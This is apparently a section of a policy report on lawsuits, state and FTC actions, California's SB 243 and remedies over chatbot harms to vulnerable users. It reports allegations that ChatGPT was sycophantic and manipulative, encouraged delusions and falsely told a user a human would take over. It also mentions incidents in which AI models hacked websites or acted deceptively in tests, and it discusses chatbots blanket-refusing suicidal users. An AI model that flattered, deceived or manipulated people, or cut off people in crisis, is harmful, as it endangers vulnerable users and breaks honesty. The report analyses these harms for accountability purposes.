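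On November 6, 2025, two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits in California. Four were about people who had killed themselves, and three came from people who had survived a crisis, including Allan Brooks. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the lawyers' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

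One of the seven lawsuits is about Zane Shamblin, who exchanged messages with ChatGPT for four hours immediately before his death. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT showed him a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there. Brooks reported something similar from his own chats. If both accounts are right, the false promise of human help was a recurring fault, and OpenAI could have checked for it by searching chats for a few phrases.

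MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 suits in San Francisco, though The Wall Street Journal counted 13. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared preliminary work, such as demands for documents, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. It lowers the cost of suing, and a damaging document found for one family can help the others.

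Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who, the lawyers say, had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the allegation is true, a filter that looks for talk of suicide might have missed much of the danger.

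| Case | Filed | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | October 2024 | A judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | Part of the coordinated San Francisco cases |
| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025 | Coordinated; still in dispute on December 1, 2026 |
| Federal suit over the Soelberg murder-suicide | December 2025 | A judge refused in April 2026 to halt it |
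| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Pending in October 2026 |
| Habib, Hill and Works v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Expected to join the coordinated cases |
| Eight state suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Pending in eight state courts when last reported |

None of the rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death. The Garcia decision only let the claims go forward, though Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which gives the plaintiffs' side, celebrates it. The Soelberg ruling, reported by Courthouse News, was about whether a federal court should wait for a parallel state case. The judge wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law on that question.

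The San Francisco cases are moving slowly. By August 2026, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the judge had got only as far as approving the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). An executive who fears only a verdict can put off a repair for years. Publicity and the risk that internal documents will come out both begin when a suit is filed, so they probably explain more of any early effect on repairs than fear of a verdict does.

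### Regulators and state governments

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the harm that chatbots do to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can publish a report on what it finds, but it can't use the study to order repairs.

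The FTC began a separate investigation in 2026, which CBS News covered that September in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14 and plans to make executives testify. This investigation has more force because it can lead to a lawsuit. But it started from incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may give little attention to distressed users.

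Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by the end of April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and several other states sent it a subpoena about users' safety. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gives the company an extra reason to settle complaints, because investors will ask how much they might cost.

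On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions, assists with suicide and violence, and gives dangerous medical advice. They also say its flattery and imitation of human emotion are a way to build dependence. To show that the safety claims were misleading, they cite the age rating OpenAI gave its app, guardrails that users can easily bypass, and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

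This legal theory avoids much of the dispute over causation. A state suing over deceptive claims can argue that OpenAI told parents its product was safer than the company knew it to be. It doesn't have to persuade a jury, as a family does, that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. But a company can avoid future claims of deception by promising less instead of repairing its chatbot. A blunt warning label would be more honest, but it would hardly make the chatbot safer if the same faults remained.

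The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on self-improving AI. Combining these issues may draw attention to the suits, but it could also let OpenAI settle by making concessions on hacking while changing little for distressed users.

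*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. That request is partly self-serving, but a common rule would also ease each developer's fear of losing users to a rival whose chatbot flatters them more.

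The first part of OpenAI's reply will depend on when the alleged incidents happened. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of them may date from before ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that the newer version may be no less dangerous, and the outside audit found gaps in its crisis referrals and parental alerts.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state, which suggests how expensive these suits can become. If a company feared a penalty of that size, the earlier hypothetical safety fix, which costs $40 million a year in lost users, would save it money by cutting the yearly chance of the penalty by just over 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI isn't yet in Meta's position, since only eight attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, joined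 October's action, compared with 42 in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Customer service bots are exempt. The definition clearly covers Character.AI and Replika, and arguably ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant but many people use for companionship.

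A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referrals to a crisis service, and the company must publish it. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

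From July 1, 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts and state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose one company refers 90,000 of 100,000 users in crisis to a hotline, and another refers 50,000 of 100,000, plus 200,000 users who are sad but not in crisis. The second company would report 250,000 referrals and look more active, although it missed five times as many people in crisis. California would learn more if it also asked how many users showed suicidal intent and what share of them got an adequate reply.

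The rules for minors have a similar weakness. They apply only when a company knows a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to check. OpenAI's age prediction does more to check ages than SB 243 requires, and it exposes the company to duties it might otherwise have avoided.

### When measuring a harm creates evidence

A company that measures how often its chatbot harms people also creates a document that plaintiffs can use against it. The Raines' lawyers have already cited test scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5, and the states cite OpenAI's admissions about its hacking incident.

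An invented example shows how strong this deterrent can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is harming users. If it is, the users will win $100 million in damages from a company that didn't know, or $300 million from one that knew and did nothing. A study to find out costs almost nothing, but a repair costs $150 million and reduces the damages to $20 million.

A company's cheapest choice is not to look for harms, at an expected cost of $50 million. The expected cost is $85 million if it looks and repairs what it finds, and $150 million if it looks and does nothing. If courts instead charged the full $300 million to any company that should have known about the harm, the expected cost of not looking would rise to $150 million, and looking and repairing would be cheapest.

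US law falls between these two versions. A company can be negligent for missing a danger it should have discovered, so ignorance is not a complete defense. But in California, punitive damages, which can far exceed ordinary damages, generally require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger. Knowing about a danger therefore still worsens a company's legal position, unless it acts on what it learned.

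OpenAI's behavior is mixed evidence on whether companies respond to this deterrent. It published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent two months after the Raine suit, when its lawyers could presumably have advised against it. But it left out how often ChatGPT gave those users a bad reply, the number that would be most useful to a plaintiff. OpenAI may have omitted that figure for other reasons, such as doubts about its quality.

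Fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs also can't explain why OpenAI wasn't looking for distress among its users in early 2025, unless its lawyers foresaw suits that nobody had yet brought against it. That fear is more of a danger for the future, when every developer will know how a plaintiff would use an internal study.

### The pressure to refuse

Fear of liability can also distort the repair itself, leading developers to focus on the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits. If a chatbot encourages someone to kill themselves, a jury can read the transcript. A death might be just as preventable when the chatbot ends the conversation and the person dies alone that night, but it is much harder to sue over because the transcript shows only a refusal and a hotline number.

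Shamblin's parents object that ChatGPT was designed to stay engaged with suicidal users rather than refuse or disengage. The Raines point out in their complaint, as Bloomberg Law describes it, that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do so in conversations about self-harm. That is a fair criticism of a chatbot that goes on to discuss suicide methods. But a company could meet both objections by cutting off anyone who mentions suicide, which many clinicians would consider a poor way to treat a frightened person.

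The companies' largest changes for minors have been blunt. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for every user under 18, and Meta removed its AI companions from teenagers' accounts. These decisions may have been right, since romantic role-play with a chatbot has obvious risks for a 13-year-old and few benefits that a teenager couldn't find elsewhere. A general assistant is different because a teenager may also use it to ask whether a friend's behavior is dangerous. ChatGPT hasn't begun refusing indiscriminately, and clinicians thought much of its advice to teenagers was sound. So the pressure to refuse is real, but it has affected ChatGPT only to a limited extent so far.

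Courts could reduce a company's incentive to end conversations with suicidal users by judging it on whether it followed a reasonable procedure that clinicians had reviewed, instead of on whether the conversation continued. The company would then have some protection if it kept a user talking and tried to connect them with someone who could help.

### What outside audits add

An audit can be faster than a lawsuit. The Youth AI Safety Institute started testing ChatGPT in mid-July 2026 and published its results in October, whereas the Raine case has lasted more than 15 months. Once an audit is published, the company also can no longer claim that it didn't know about the problems.

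Outside tests have prompted at least one small repair, OpenAI's update to its help page on parental alerts, and may have contributed to Google's improvements to Gemini. However, the institute can't make OpenAI fix the alerts themselves. Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe version for teenagers, but OpenAI can decline.

Audits may have more influence when others can act on them. A regulator can use an audit to decide what to demand, a school can use it to decide which chatbot to allow, and a plaintiff can cite it to show that a company had notice of a fault.

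### Remedies for each cause

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required incident reporting | Poor measurement | A company can't benefit from failing to count | Bad definitions produce useless numbers |
| Researchers' access to data | Poor measurement and technical difficulty | Outsiders can check figures and test repairs | Privacy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Safety staff's lack of authority | Warnings get out sooner | It reveals only what employees know |
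| A safety veto over releases | Lack of authority and fear of losing users | A popular but harmful version doesn't launch | It can't force a company to build anything |

Required reporting most directly addresses what deters companies from measuring harms. US makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the report doesn't count as an admission of fault. Under a similar rule for chatbots, Brooks's first email to OpenAI's support team could have started a 30-day reporting deadline, and someone would have had to read the email carefully.

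A reporting rule would need two parts. Companies could report deaths and serious complaints individually. Individual reports wouldn't be useful for common signs, such as the signs of suicidal planning that 1.2 million people a week show on ChatGPT. For these, companies could publish rates based on shared definitions and checked by clinicians. Curi reports that the Trump administration has announced an industry-wide mandate to notify it of AI incidents immediately. The administration was responding to misuse of government computer systems, so the mandate may not cover psychological harm.

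With access to company data, outside researchers could look for harms themselves instead of relying on what the company reports. They could compare users who received an update with similar users who hadn't yet received it, or follow volunteers for months to see whether delusions grow. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, though lawmakers wrote it mainly for social networks and search engines. Chat logs are more intimate than most social media posts, so sharing them poses a greater privacy risk. Having researchers analyze the logs in a secure facility, without taking copies away, would reduce that risk, and volunteers could supply their own logs for studies that need to follow individuals.

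Whistleblower protection would help when employees have seen a danger and their managers haven't acted. Gretchen Krueger tested OpenAI's technology in 2020, and the public learned of her results about five years later. Employees have some reason to fear speaking out. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn. One had been a contact for an independent evaluator of the hacking incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information", and they deny sharing anything outside their job mandates.

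Existing whistleblower protections may not cover warnings about psychological harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A chatbot that contributes to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations might not qualify. A broader law would still have done little about users' distress in early 2025, because most OpenAI employees had no figures on it to leak.

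A safety veto would have been most useful for the April 2025 update, when testers had doubts but could only try to persuade others. A mistaken veto would have done little harm, perhaps delaying the update by two weeks while engineers ran another test. A veto would have been less useful where the problem was a missing feature. Meta's safety staff could not have used one to make the company build parental controls, although they could have refused to release the AI companions without them.

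A release veto also wouldn't cover decisions about individual users. OPB reports that families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting now allege that public relations officials, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the suspect's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes their account of its internal decisions. If the families are right, the safety team needed authority over referrals as well as launches.

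A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss will hesitate to block a launch that the chief executive wants. The company could require its board to approve any dismissal, or let an outside evaluator delay a release for a fixed period, such as 30 days. It could also require managers who override a safety objection to send a regulator their written reasons. The company would still make the final decision under this rule, but an executive who wanted to launch another version like HH would have to sign an explanation of why the users' ratings mattered more than the testers' doubts.
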